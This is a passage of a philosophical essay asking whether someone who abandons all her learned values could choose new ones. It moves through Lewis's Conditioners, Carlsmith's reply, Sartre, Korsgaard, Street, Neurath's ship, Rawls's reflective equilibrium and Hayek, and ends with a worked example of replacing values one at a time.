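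*The Poison of Subjectivism* gives an example of a reform Lewis approved of. The Stoics and Confucius told people not to do to others what they would not like done to themselves, and the later Christian rule was to do as they would be done by. Anyone who accepted the older rule could see that the new one extended it, even if he thought it went too far. Lewis contrasted this with Nietzsche's morality, which he thought people could accept only if they first scrapped the old morality entirely. He compared Nietzsche's proposal to telling a man to throw away his loaf and try eating bricks and centipedes.

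That seems unfair to Nietzsche in *Daybreak*, where he appeals to his readers' Christian honesty. This appeal is close to the first kind of criticism that Lewis allowed.

Lewis admitted that it can be hard to say where internal criticism ends and external criticism begins. Internal criticism depends on what a precept's defenders are willing to rank above it. Suppose a family teaches that a son must avenge any insult, and puts this duty above everything else. His sister thinks that human life matters more. On a strict reading of Lewis, she could only argue that revenge fails to express the honour it is supposed to express. If Lewis allows her to appeal to the wider human tradition, which condemns murder almost everywhere, she has a much better case. But then the Innovator could make the same appeal, since he too uses one part of the tradition to criticise another.

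### The Conditioners

According to Lewis, the Innovator contradicts himself by using the values he claims to reject. At the end of the second lecture, Lewis described people who avoid this contradiction by giving up the idea of value altogether. They regard feelings of duty as an interesting psychological leftover, and remake human beings simply because they want to. Lewis called this "a very possible position" and said that nobody could accuse those who hold it of contradicting themselves, so he did not claim that dropping every value is impossible.

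In the third lecture he imagined such people in power. Through selective breeding, prenatal conditioning and an education based on a perfect psychology, a few "Conditioners" can give later generations any conscience they like. Teachers had always tried to shape children, but Lewis thought they were passing on values that they were bound by themselves. The Conditioners have to choose which values to produce, and Lewis asked what could guide that choice.

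At first they may feel a duty to do humanity good. Lewis thought they could keep feeling this only if they were confused, since they have to decide, among other things, whether anyone should have a sense of duty. He wrote that duty was "up for trial" and could not also be the judge.

Lewis rejected the suggestion that the Conditioners could simply give people what most of them want, such as food, art and a long life. He denied that everyone wants the same things. Even if everyone did, the Conditioners would need a motive for working hard on other people's behalf. They could not appeal to duty or to the survival of the species, because they have not yet decided whether to keep either as a value.

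Lewis concluded that only "I want" would remain. A sceptic can discredit justice by persuading people that its demands have no authority, but can't discredit an urge to scratch in this way, because nobody thinks it has any. Lewis thought the Conditioners would follow whichever impulse was strongest at the time, which would depend on such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. Some of their impulses might be kind, but they would have no grounds for encouraging those unless they judged that kindness is good, and that would put them back inside the Tao. Lewis also conjectured that they would hate the people they had made.

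The Conditioners are in the position Ann hoped to reach, where she has dropped all her values but still wants her lunch. Lewis's description of them touches on all four versions of the argument. They cannot justify a choice of values or choose values for a reason, "good" and "bad" have no content when applied to them, and only their impulses motivate them.

Lewis gave a separate argument about motivation in the first lecture, where he said that the intellect can do little against the body without trained feelings. He would rather play cards against a moral sceptic who was raised to believe that gentlemen don't cheat than against a blameless moral philosopher who was raised among card sharps. This is plausible, but it supports only part of the motivation version, because the philosopher still judges what is right even if he fails to act on it.

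### Keeping some values and dropping others

Lewis's first conclusion is hard to refute. He ruled out three sources of value besides the Tao, which doesn't show that there is no fourth. But he defined the Tao broadly, to include any practical principle that everyone knows by reason, so a fourth source would probably count as part of it. If Kant had succeeded in deriving the moral law from reason alone, Lewis could have said that Kant had rediscovered the Tao.

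The appendix does not settle the matter, and Lewis said there that he was not trying to prove the Tao valid by showing that everyone agreed with it. He was more combative in *The Poison of Subjectivism*, where he called it a lie that cultures have no common moral tradition. He thought that many apparent moral differences were really differences about fact. People once hunted witches because they believed in them, and people who no longer believe in witches still hunt spies. Even if the agreement is as wide as he thought, it shows only which values people have had so far. The case against Ann requires only that she start from some value or other, which is a much weaker claim than Lewis's first conclusion.

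The second conclusion does not follow from the first. Suppose a woman learned all the history she knows from one textbook. She notices that chapter nine contradicts the dates in the eight chapters before it, and she stops believing chapter nine. She need not disbelieve the whole book just because one author wrote it, since she has better grounds for trusting the chapters that agree with each other. Values from a single tradition could differ in authority too.

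Lewis's own reformer relies on some precepts carrying more weight than others, because he criticises a precept by showing that it conflicts with a more fundamental one. Lewis also admitted that the traditions contain contradictions. Nobody can follow two contradictory precepts, so even someone who accepts the Tao has to give up part of it. Imprimis' *C.S. Lewis on Moral Education* (2005), which is sympathetic to Lewis, likewise allows people to criticise individual moral truths in the Tao.

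A weaker principle still holds. If someone rejects one value for a reason that applies equally to the values she keeps, she must either reject those too or withdraw the reason. Lewis complained of the opponent who picks out one precept "for no reason that he can give" and ignores the rest. If Ann drops honesty because it came from her upbringing, she can't consistently keep kindness, which came from the same place. But if she drops loyalty because it makes her unkind to strangers, her reason doesn't count against kindness.

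The Innovator can pass this test too. He could drop a duty to ancestors if he showed that it harmed living children and that even people who honour their ancestors care more about their children. But he could not drop it merely because nobody can derive it from facts, since the same is true of his duty to posterity.

### Judging by values that one could change

In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Lewis's claim that duty cannot be both on trial and the judge. The essay is about how far people may shape the values of later generations and of AI systems, and Carlsmith thought some people now alive might end up in a position like that of the Conditioners.

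Carlsmith considers someone who regards her values as products of nature, with no objective morality behind them, and who has the power to change them. She asks whether to stop loving joy, beauty and flourishing, and to love rocks, suffering and cruelty instead. She can refuse because the change would lead her to create a world full of cruelty, which she doesn't want. Lewis would object that she is relying on her love of joy to decide whether to keep that love. Carlsmith answers in a note that, strictly speaking, she is using the love she has now to judge between two loves she might have later.

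This seems right. Lewis's comparison with a trial works only if she has to stop relying on a value as soon as she asks whether to keep it. She can ask whether she wants to be honest in ten years and still be honest while she thinks about it.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about language, in reply to Lewis's claim that "good" has no content for people who get to decide what it will mean. He says that someone who could make "dog" refer to cats starting tomorrow can still talk sensibly about dogs today.

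He also complains that Lewis tries to frighten readers into believing in objective morality. Even if people without that belief became tyrants, that would not make it true. He doesn't think they have to become tyrants either, since a person can regard cows and trees as wholly natural and still be a vegetarian or want to protect forests. He concedes that without objective morality it is hard to distinguish moral teaching from conditioning. Parents can't simply appeal to the values their small child already has, because the child may not have settled values yet. He adds that creating someone with chosen values differs from overwriting the values of someone who already exists.

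None of this helps Ann. Carlsmith's naturalist has changed her mind about what her values are, but she never gives them up, and she could not answer the question about cruelty without them. Lewis wrongly treated changing one's mind about what values are and giving them up as a single step. He thought that people who saw morality as a natural product they could control had already placed themselves outside it.

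A defender of Lewis could say that this naturalist isn't really a Conditioner. Lewis wrote that if the Conditioners accepted duty, they would be subject to conscience and would no longer be its makers. On this reading she is still inside the Tao, whatever she believes about its origins. But then Lewis has to give up his claim that only confusion could keep her there. He also has to give up his claim in *The Poison of Subjectivism* that people who create conscience cannot be subject to it because every creator stands outside his creation. That claim is doubtful anyway, since a member of parliament who votes for a lower speed limit then has to drive within it.

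The defender does better to answer that the naturalist has no way to show that her judgement is correct. Suppose another person loves cruelty and has the same power over his values. He decides not to start loving joy, because there would then be less cruelty in the world. He has reasoned just as she did. Lewis held that a measuring rod must be independent of the things it measures, and neither of these two has an independent rod. Carlsmith accepts that without objective morality people have to guide themselves. He has shown that the naturalist can judge, but not that she judges better than the lover of cruelty. If moral realism is true, there is a standard that could settle which of them is right, but Lewis does not show that it is true. He argues only that people must believe in it to have values at all, and the naturalist looks like a counterexample.

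The defender can also go back to Lewis's point about conflicting instincts. Suppose a woman who is both ambitious and kind could take a pill that would remove her kindness. Her ambition gives her a reason to take it, and her kindness a reason to refuse. If she already thinks one matters more, she can decide by that ranking, as Lewis's reformer does. If she has no ranking, her present values don't settle whether she should take the pill. She may act on whichever feeling is stronger that day, as Lewis predicted the Conditioners would.

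## 1945 to 2010: Whether an agent without values could choose new ones

The woman with the pill has two values and no ranking between them. A student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had the same problem during the German occupation of France. Sartre told his story in a lecture in Paris in October 1945, published in 1946 as *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. The student wanted to go to England and join the Free French Forces to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his father was half inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived alone with the student and had no other comfort. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas if he left, he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

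Christian doctrine required the student to love his neighbour, but his mother and his fellow countrymen were both his neighbours. Kant's ethics required him to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but he risked treating the soldiers fighting for him as means if he stayed with his mother, and her as a means if he joined them. He had thought of following whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre objected that the only way to find out whether he loved his mother enough to stay was to stay, so the strength of his love could not help him decide. Even asking for advice was a kind of choice, because anyone who goes to a priest in the resistance rather than one who collaborates already has a fair idea of what he will hear. Sartre told the student that he was free and must choose, "that is to say, invent".

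Sartre thought that everyone is in this position about every value. Someone who makes a paper-knife knows what it is for before he makes it. In Sartre's view nobody designed human beings for a purpose, so they exist first and decide afterwards what to be. He wrote that an officer who orders an attack realises that the course he chose has value only because he chose it. If Sartre is right, Ann has lost nothing that other people have. She differs from them only in having noticed that people invent their values.

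Critics complained that this made morality a matter of whim. Sartre answered that the student can't avoid choosing, since refusing to choose is also a choice, and that he sets an example for all mankind whatever he chooses. Sartre also compared the student to a painter, who has no rule for which picture he ought to paint but does not paint at random.

The first of these answers shows that the student's choice is unavoidable and serious, but not that he can have a reason for it. A prisoner forced to guess heads or tails for his life can't avoid choosing either, but he has no reason to say heads. The comparison with painting is better, but a painter needs taste to see that the red in a half-finished canvas is wrong, and he got much of that taste from looking at other people's pictures.

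Another of Sartre's examples raises the same doubt. In prison he met a Jesuit who had lost his father as a child, been unhappy in love at about eighteen and failed a military examination at twenty-two. The man took this as a sign from God that he should seek holiness instead of worldly success. Sartre pointed out that the man could have decided to become a carpenter or a revolutionary, so the interpretation was entirely his own. But the Jesuit had gone to a religious institution on a free scholarship. He presumably learned there that a person could live for holiness, which a boy from another school might never have considered.

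### Why the student had a dilemma

In the 1970s the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor objected to the idea of choosing one's basic values in this way. He used the term "strong evaluation" to mean distinguishing things of higher worth from things that matter less. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, the term first appears in his paper "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which he later revised as "What Is Human Agency?". Middelkoop explains that Taylor rejected Sartre's theory because it ignores strong evaluations, and people can make a radical choice only on the basis of these.

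Sartre's student had a dilemma because he already thought that leaving his mother would be a betrayal, and that letting others fight for his country would be one too. If these claims had force only because he had chosen to give it to them, he could have solved his problem by deciding that his mother's despair did not matter. He couldn't do that, which is presumably why he went to Sartre for advice. Without either claim, he could only have picked whichever of England or France he felt like, as a shopper picks one of two identical tins of soup.

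Sartre could answer that the student had chosen both claims himself earlier. Sartre thought that what people call their will usually comes from a "prior and more spontaneous decision". But the same question arises about that decision. If the student made it for a reason, he already valued something, and if he made it for no reason, he was picking then. Kant faced the same regress about a person's first maxim.

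Taylor also held that people cannot do without strong evaluation. According to *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), he thought that a person with no framework of such evaluations would be in what he called an identity crisis. Taylor is right about the student, who has values and can't decide to be without them. But people come out of crises, so somebody who really had no values might still be able to pick one and carry on from there.

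### What a person needs before asking how to live

Frankfurt thought that people need to care about something before they can find reasons to care about anything else, so he argued in *The Reasons of Love* that asking how one should live is the wrong place to start. A person first has to find out what she does care about, which is a factual question about herself. Frankfurt was close to Sartre in thinking that his children were precious to him because he loved them, rather than the reverse. But he did not think that he had chosen to love them or could choose to stop.

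Frankfurt's question has no useful answer for Ann if she cares about nothing. If she finds that she still loves her sister, she can use that love to answer it, but then she has not dropped all her values. Her love may also be a value that nobody taught her.

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, argued in the third lecture of *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people need a conception of who they are in order to have reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, she starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and question whether to act on it. To answer, they need what she calls a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. The encyclopedia gives the example of Adam, a music teacher, an American citizen and Robert's friend. Being a teacher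 gives him special obligations to his pupils, but only because he endorses that role. If he came to see teaching as only a way to pay the rent, he would lose this source of reasons.

Ann used to value herself as a friend, and this would have given her a reason to take her friend's request seriously. Korsgaard thought that such identities come and go but that one value lies behind all of them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

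1. Adam can act for reasons only if he values himself under some description.
2. He could stop being a teacher, a citizen or Robert's friend, so none of these roles explains why he needs a description at all.
3. He needs one because he is human, which for Korsgaard means that he has the capacity to reason about what to do.
4. So whenever he treats one of his roles as a source of reasons, he is treating his own humanity as valuable.
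5. Other people have the same humanity, so he must value it in them too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fourth step rests on the idea that things have value because rational beings give it to them for reasons. On this account, anyone who values anything must also value the rational capacity that makes this possible.

Step 4 is doubtful. Adam also needs oxygen to value anything, but that doesn't commit him to valuing oxygen for its own sake. A source of value also doesn't have to be valuable itself, just as a queen can make somebody a knight without being one. Korsgaard could answer that Adam's reason is part of him in a way that oxygen is not, and that he can't trust its verdicts while thinking it worthless. But this shows at most that he must trust his reason, as he trusts his eyes when he crosses the road.

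The last step has a further problem. Even if Adam has to value his own humanity, he might value it because it is his. Korsgaard would say this is incoherent. She held that a Mafioso, for example, cannot justify his conduct by any universal principle, so he fails as a rational agent and does not really govern his own life. But he may plan carefully, control his temper and keep every promise to his associates, so it is hard to see what he fails at apart from morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have attacked both the claim that moral norms follow from what it is to be an agent and the claim that nobody can avoid being one.

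Sartre made a similar argument near the end of his lecture. He held that once a man sees that values depend on him, he can want only one thing, "freedom as the foundation of all values", and that he must then want it for other people as well. Sartre left the rest of morality open. Maggie Tulliver, in George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*, gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to someone else. Sartre thought that a heroine of Stendhal's would have taken him, and that the two women's moralities were equivalent because both aimed at freedom. But freedom isn't worth wanting just because values depend on it. Somebody could agree that she is free and find it a burden, and Sartre himself described people as condemned to be free.

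If Korsgaard's argument works, however, it shows that anyone who values something must value humanity. Ann could escape this conclusion by valuing nothing. Korsgaard replies that Ann can't keep this up, because she has to act, and in acting for reasons she will take on some identity. If Korsgaard is right about this too, Ann has a value that she can't lose and did not get from her parents. She would have to weigh the employer's humanity as well as her friend's, and she would have a basis for choosing new values. The third premise would then be false, as Aquinas and Kant also believed.

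### Emptying the set

Sharon Street, another American philosopher, agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the standpoint of someone who values things, but denies that this standpoint has to include humanity or any other particular value. Her 2008 article "Constructivism About Reasons", as quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, defines a fact as a reason for someone to do something if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Street also thinks the fact is a reason because the judgement withstands this scrutiny. So a judgement can be correct or mistaken, but only by the standards of that person's other judgements.

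A course handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), illustrates this with one of Street's examples. A traveller judges that he has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and the only way to do so is by plane. If he were fully aware of the facts and still denied that he had a reason to board a plane, Street would say that he did not really judge that he had to get to Rome, because part of making such a judgement is accepting the necessary means. So the judgement that he has a reason to board a plane withstands scrutiny, and he does have that reason. He has it even if he wrongly thinks there is a fast train, because it depends on the facts about transport and not on his opinion of them.

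Now suppose that the traveller no longer has the judgement about Rome, and has no others. Whether "I have a reason to board a plane" still withstands scrutiny depends on what scrutiny requires. If his other judgements have to support it, it fails, and so does every other judgement he might try. If it only has to avoid conflict with his other judgements, it passes, but so would "I have conclusive reason to stay at home" and "I have conclusive reason to burn down the airport", because there is nothing for them to conflict with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the stricter reading, since it says that on views like Street's a normative claim is true if a particular person's evaluative standpoint entails it. On either reading, the test can't help the traveller choose, because it rejects every option or accepts every option.

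Street's test requires people to take the necessary means to their ends, whatever they value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks there could be an internally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun, and that he would have reasons to torture them. Korsgaard has to say that Caligula makes a mistake by his own standards. If Street is right, he makes none, and valuing as such limits how people pursue their ends but doesn't give them any ends.

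Street has claimed one exception. She thinks that every possible standpoint commits a person to constructivism itself, and supports this with an argument from evolution. Guardo replies that her argument relies on standards for what people should believe, such as preferring the simpler and clearer of two scientific theories. Since Street also thinks that reasons for belief depend on each person's standpoint, someone with strange enough standards would have no reason to accept her conclusion. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually believes what the evidence makes likely but thinks she should not when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. If Guardo is right, nothing follows from every standpoint. Even if Street is right, someone who accepted constructivism and valued nothing would still not know whether to go to Rome.

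The case of the traveller with no judgements therefore strongly supports the choice version if constructivism is true. *Applications in Metaethics* gives a reason to doubt that the example about Rome establishes constructivism. Suppose Tom judges that Mary must get to Rome, and that she can only get there by plane. According to Tom's judgements, Mary has a reason to fly, but it plainly doesn't follow that she has one. So Street has to explain why a person's judgements create reasons when they are about himself, and the handout argues that she can do this only by relying on a normative intuition. A moral realist can accept what she says about consistency but deny that it settles what anyone has reason to do. He can say that Ann has a reason not to deceive the employer even if none of her judgements supports it. But Ann couldn't choose honesty for that reason unless she had some way of recognising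 it.

### Picking first and finding reasons afterwards

Suppose Ann makes a radical choice by tossing her coin, and it lands in favour of human happiness. She now seems to have a reason for everything she does to make people happier, and she can use happiness to decide what to tell her friend. She had no reason for the first choice, but most people had no reason for their first values either, because they got them from their parents as arbitrarily as Ann got hers from the coin.

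According to a blog summary of Street's article, *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), she thinks people may need a radical choice to settle a dilemma, and perhaps also to adopt the standpoint of valuing things in the first place. The blogger doubts that anyone can leave that standpoint. Street ranks conflicting judgements by how strongly someone holds them and how central they are to her other values. Sartre's student would therefore need a radical choice only for his dilemma, and only if neither of his commitments went deeper than the other. If his love for his mother were central to most of what he valued and his wish for revenge were not, his existing values would already settle the dilemma.

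The choice version allows Ann to pick a value by tossing a coin, but defenders of picking usually want her to end up with a value that she has reason to live by. Street's definition makes that difficult because it tests a judgement against the person's *other* judgements, and Ann has none when the coin lands. Her judgement that happiness is worth promoting then has no better standing than the traveller's judgement about the plane. It can support later decisions, such as visiting a lonely neighbour, but she has no other judgement that supports it.

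*Applications in Metaethics* recommends deleting the word "other" for a different reason. If the strength of a judgement helps determine whether it survives a conflict, a person's standpoint should include the judgement she is testing. With that change, Ann's judgement about happiness could support itself. A judgement in favour of national glory could have done the same if the coin had landed the other way.

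Ann might also toss the coin and find that nothing has changed. Suppose she knows that a visit would make her neighbour happier but sees no reason to go. Street would have to say that Ann doesn't value happiness, whatever she announced when the coin landed. People can't usually make themselves see something as a reason just by deciding to, and Frankfurt thought much the same about love.

Suppose instead that it works, and on the first day Ann does see the visit as worth making. Whether her choice still influences her a month later depends on what happens to a chosen project over time. Webber (2023) explains in *Rethinking Existentialism* that Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir disagreed about this. For Sartre, a project has no inertia and lasts only as long as a person goes on endorsing it. So when visiting the neighbour becomes tedious, Ann can toss the coin again without breaking any commitment.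 Beauvoir thought that projects gradually gain influence over people who keep endorsing them. After ten years of endorsing hers, Ann might care deeply about happiness, like someone who took up the violin on a bet and now can't imagine life without it.

Beauvoir's account seems truer to how people change, but it doesn't explain why Ann should keep going through the first few months. Descartes's lost travellers have a reason to keep walking in one direction, because they want to get out of the forest. Ann would also need to want something, such as to be consistent or to have values again. If she wants that for its own sake, and uses it to judge whether she should give up, she already had a value when she tossed the coin. If she doesn't, she may continue out of habit and come to care about happiness without ever having a reason to.

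The argument above applies only if Ann starts with nothing. But she resolved only to drop her learned values, and she still wants lunch and a quiet afternoon. Street doesn't think wanting things is enough, because passing desires don't set standards for each other as judgements about reasons do. In an example from *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)*, a man will die unless a surgeon removes his diseased leg. There is nothing wrong with his wanting both to live and to keep his leg. But if he judges that he has reason to go on living, he can't consistently deny that he has a reason to let the surgeon operate.

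The pang Ann felt for her friend may be more than a passing desire. Street thinks value depends on attitudes, and according to *Applications in Metaethics*, these include unreflective tendencies to experience something as counting in favour of an action. If Ann was born with a tendency to experience other people's distress as a reason to help, she could choose kindness again for a reason that nobody taught her. This would refute the choice version as a claim about agents who have given up only their learned values, but not as a claim about agents who value nothing at all.

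Ann would still have Lewis's problem when the pang moved her to help her friend but her wish to stay out of trouble held her back. Street's ranking could settle this for most people, because one of the two would be more central to their other values. Ann has given up all her other values, so neither is more central, and she can only go by which feeling is stronger.

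## 1932 to the 1990s: Changing values one at a time

Ann's difficulty comes from dropping all her values on the same day. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath thought scientists would be equally stuck if they gave up all their beliefs at once. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he compared them to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock and start again with the best materials.

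### Rebuilding a ship at sea

Neurath belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to express all the sciences in a single language. Another member, Rudolf Carnap, held that "protocol sentences", which record what somebody observed at a particular time, needed no checking. Neurath replied with the example of Kalon, a scholar who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he saw only a table in the room at 3:16, and with his right that he saw only a bird. Scientists can't accept both records, so they have to be willing to discard even an eyewitness report.

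According to Neurath, scientists compare each new sentence with the ones they already accept. If it conflicts with them, they can reject it or change some of the others to fit it. They may eventually discard any sentence, but they can test one only by relying on others. In a 1921 essay, he had already written that sailors rebuilding their ship must replace each beam as soon as they remove it, using the rest of the ship for support. He added that they could renew the entire ship this way.

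The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the image famous in 1960, and moral philosophers later borrowed it. Rosalind Hursthouse used it to defend virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person instead of from rules or consequences. According to Atheist Ethicist (2018), a philosophy blog, she argued that nobody can build an ethics from scratch, so failing to do so is no objection to her theory. People can only try to improve the moral beliefs they already have. The blogger adds that, given enough time, this method could turn a rowboat into a cruise ship.

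Hursthouse agreed with the philosopher John McDowell that people can defend the virtues only from within the ethical outlook they acquired in their upbringing. Suppose a man grew up believing that courage means never admitting to fear. He may then watch a friend admit that she is terrified and go to the doctor anyway, and realise that she is being brave. He can recognise this because he already knows something about courage, so he is using his old idea of courage to correct it. He could not find out whether that idea was right from a biologist's description of how human beings eat, mate and fight.

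Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath’s Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in dock, not at sea. The objection to the metaphor is fair, since removing a plank below the waterline would probably sink the ship. It matters for ethics only if people have a value they could not do without even while replacing it.

### Adjusting judgements and principles

Neurath's image does not explain how to decide which planks are rotten. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls proposed a method for revising moral beliefs, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person begins with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she changes whichever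 she finds less convincing, and she continues until her principles and judgements agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

For example, Clara thinks it is wrong to break a lunch date with a friend because a better invitation has arrived. She also thinks it is right to break one to drive an injured stranger to hospital. She tries the principle "always keep your promises", which fits the first judgement but not the second, so she changes it to "keep your promises unless breaking one prevents serious harm". Then she remembers promising her son a day at the seaside and going shopping instead. She had thought this was fine, because promises to children don't really count. Her principle makes no exception for children, and she can't find a good reason to add one, so this time she gives up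 the judgement.

Clara has so far compared her judgements with one principle and a small correction to it. Rawls wanted people to also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from philosophy and the sciences. She might ask whether she should keep promises only when this produces the most happiness, or read about how children learn to trust their parents. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, added that these theories need support of their own. Otherwise Clara could invent a theory to fit her judgement about children and then count it as a second reason for that judgement.

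Clara does not have to keep any of her original judgements. Rawls was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but he called even such convictions "provisional fixed points". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to reject much of what she believed. Catherine Elgin is more cautious and gives initial beliefs some weight, though she too thinks people can give them up for a reason.

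But a principle can change Clara's view only if she finds it convincing, so she needs some moral judgements at every stage. The method would therefore not help Ann on the morning after her resolution.

### Every value, but not all of them together

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist best known for defending free markets, made a similar claim about whole societies in "The Errors of Constructivism", a lecture he gave at Salzburg in January 1970. Hayek used "constructivism" to mean the belief that people designed their morals and institutions and can therefore redesign them as they like, not the theory about reasons that Street and Korsgaard defend. Diamond's *F. A. Hayek on Constructivism and Ethics* (1980) lists Descartes, Bentham and Marx among those Hayek accused of constructivism in his sense.

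*Bonus Quotation of the Day*, by DBx, reproduces a passage of the lecture in which Hayek says that a social scientist must claim the right to examine and judge each value of his society. Hayek adds that he can never question all of them "at one and the same time", because he can judge one only by the whole body of the others. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) gives another passage, in which Hayek calls it an illusion that reason lets anyone rise above the values of his civilisation and judge it from outside. He says that "all we can ever do is to confront one part with the other parts".

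Hayek's rule protects no particular value from criticism. Similarly, any sailor on a ship may sleep, as long as someone is awake to keep watch. AIER, an American institute that shares Hayek's support for free markets, also reads him this way and denies that he left people trapped in the status quo.

Hayek's claim holds only if questioning a value means setting it aside, because people can question all their values while still using them, as Carlsmith's naturalist did.

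Diamond objects that Hayek's view amounts to relativism. Most people want to say that the massacres under Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, were wrong absolutely, and not only by Western standards. The example does little damage to Hayek's method, because Ugandans could condemn Amin by their own traditions, which also forbade murder. Diamond's real complaint is about what makes such a verdict true. On that question Hayek went further than his method required, by denying that there could be any absolute system of morals independent of the social order people live in. A moral realist can reject this claim and still agree that people have to look for the truth by comparing their values with one another.

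Another passage that Diamond quotes has a more serious problem. In it, Hayek says the ultimate test of a society's rules is whether the actions they permit or require are compatible. Suppose custom allows two families to water their fields from the same small stream on the same morning. They can't both do it, so the custom needs changing. The test is sensible for irrigation, but a society in which masters give orders and slaves carry them out could pass it easily. Hayek also seems to judge every other rule by this test, without saying which value people could use to judge the test itself.

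### Replacing five values

Neurath thought the sailors could end up with an entirely new ship, and a similar case shows how a person could end up with entirely new values. Ruth grows up with five values: obedience to her elders, family honour, loyalty to her relatives, thrift and piety. Over forty years she replaces them one at a time. Before each change, she asks whether it is right by the other four values she holds at that point.

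| Step | Ruth gives up | She takes up | Why the change seems right by her other four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obedience | Truthfulness | Her uncle's orders are ruining her relatives, wasting money and making the family a laughing stock. Her scripture praises people who speak the truth to their elders. |
| 2 | Family honour | Fairness | To keep up appearances, she has been hiding debts from shopkeepers. Paying what she owes is more honest, costs less in the end, spares her relatives the debts and avoids the sin of pride. |
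| 3 | Family loyalty | Kindness to anyone | Her cousins expect her to lie for them and lend them money they will waste. Strangers have a better claim to her help, and her scripture tells her to love her neighbour. |
| 4 | Thrift | Generosity | She admits that she has more than she needs. It seems unfair and unkind to keep it all, and her scripture praises giving. |
| 5 | Piety | Tolerance | She no longer believes the doctrines. They condemn people who were born into other faiths, which now seems unfair, unkind and mean-spirited. |

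Ruth ends up with truthfulness, fairness, kindness, generosity and tolerance, and none of the values she began with. Like Ann in the slower version of her story, she has always had other values to judge by. The argument rules out giving up all of one's values at once, but it allows each of Ruth's five steps, so it does not rule out replacing them all over time.

Ruth's old values might survive in her new ones, because she uses some of the old values to choose their replacements. She consults four values at each step. In the first step, all four are values she grew up with, then three, two, one and none. Her original values therefore account for ten of the twenty consultations and have no direct part in the last change. They still influence it indirectly, since she uses fairness to judge her religion, and she took up fairness partly because she was thrifty and pious.

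This influence doesn't require anything to last from beginning to end. In Lewis Carroll's word game Doublets, a player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. COLD becomes CORD, then CARD, then WARD, then WARM, which shares no letters with COLD and means the opposite.

At twenty, Ruth would probably have been horrified by the person she became at sixty, who has no religion, contradicts her elders and gives the family's money to strangers. She approved of each step by the values she held at the time, but her first five values might not have supported the final result. The same process could take someone from kindness to cruelty. An official might accept a small harshness for the sake of order, then a larger one for the sake of consistency, and eventually come to think that mercy is a weakness. He would approve of his final values just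 as Ruth approves of hers, so this approval is poor evidence that either of them has improved.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose Ruth had examined piety first, while she still valued obedience, honour, loyalty and thrift. Her elders were pious, her family's reputation depended on it and prayer cost no money, so she might have kept her religion for life. Rawls conceded that the course of someone's reflection may affect which principles she settles on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order in which moral cases were presented affected even professional philosophers' judgements, and that reflection did not reduce this effect.

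### A value that is never on trial

In Carroll's game, every step must be a word, and this rule never changes. Ruth may have something similar, because she tries to make her values fit together throughout the forty years. If this aim is also a value, she has kept one of the six values she started with.

Avoiding contradictions may be part of making judgements rather than a value, much as Street thinks that accepting the necessary means is part of having an end. But if Ruth prizes harmony among her values for its own sake, then it is a sixth value and she has to examine it like the others. She could examine it in light of her kindness, and might conclude that she has become too fond of tidy principles and too hard on people who don't live by any. She could then stop prizing harmony, though she still couldn't judge that she both ought and ought not to visit her cousin.

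The example fails if Ruth decides every question by one value that she never examines. Suppose she puts piety above everything else and makes each change only because her scripture supports it. She can still replace her other four values, with piety determining each replacement. But none of those values can outweigh piety, so she will remain pious unless piety itself gives her a reason to question it, as Christian honesty did for Nietzsche.

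If Aquinas, Kant or Korsgaard is right, Ruth also has a value that she can't lose. But she didn't learn it, so she could still have replaced all the values she learned.

Whether replacing her values this slowly would satisfy Ann depends on what she disliked about the ones she had learned. If she disliked having taken them on trust, the slow method helps, because she would have a reason for every change. It helps much less if she disliked that they came from her upbringing, because she would have chosen each new value with the help of earlier ones. A woman from a different family could have followed the same procedure and ended up with different values.

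A person can also give up the values behind those reasons. Ruth took up fairness partly to save money and protect her relatives, but by sixty she no longer values thrift or family loyalty. If somebody then asks her why fairness matters, she has to defend it with values she still holds, such as kindness and tolerance. Coherentists think this is enough, because beliefs can justify one another by fitting together. Foundationalists think justification has to end in something that needs no further support, so they will ask what justifies Ruth's five values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers read reflective equilibrium in the coherentist way.

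### Starting from bad values

Ruth was fortunate that some of her original values were good. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that people's most confident moral beliefs are the most likely to be true. If they aren't, a person could spend years adjusting her beliefs to fit one another and end up with a consistent set of errors. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the extreme example of someone whose considered judgement is that people are morally required to kill at random, and who could follow every step of Rawls's method and still believe it.

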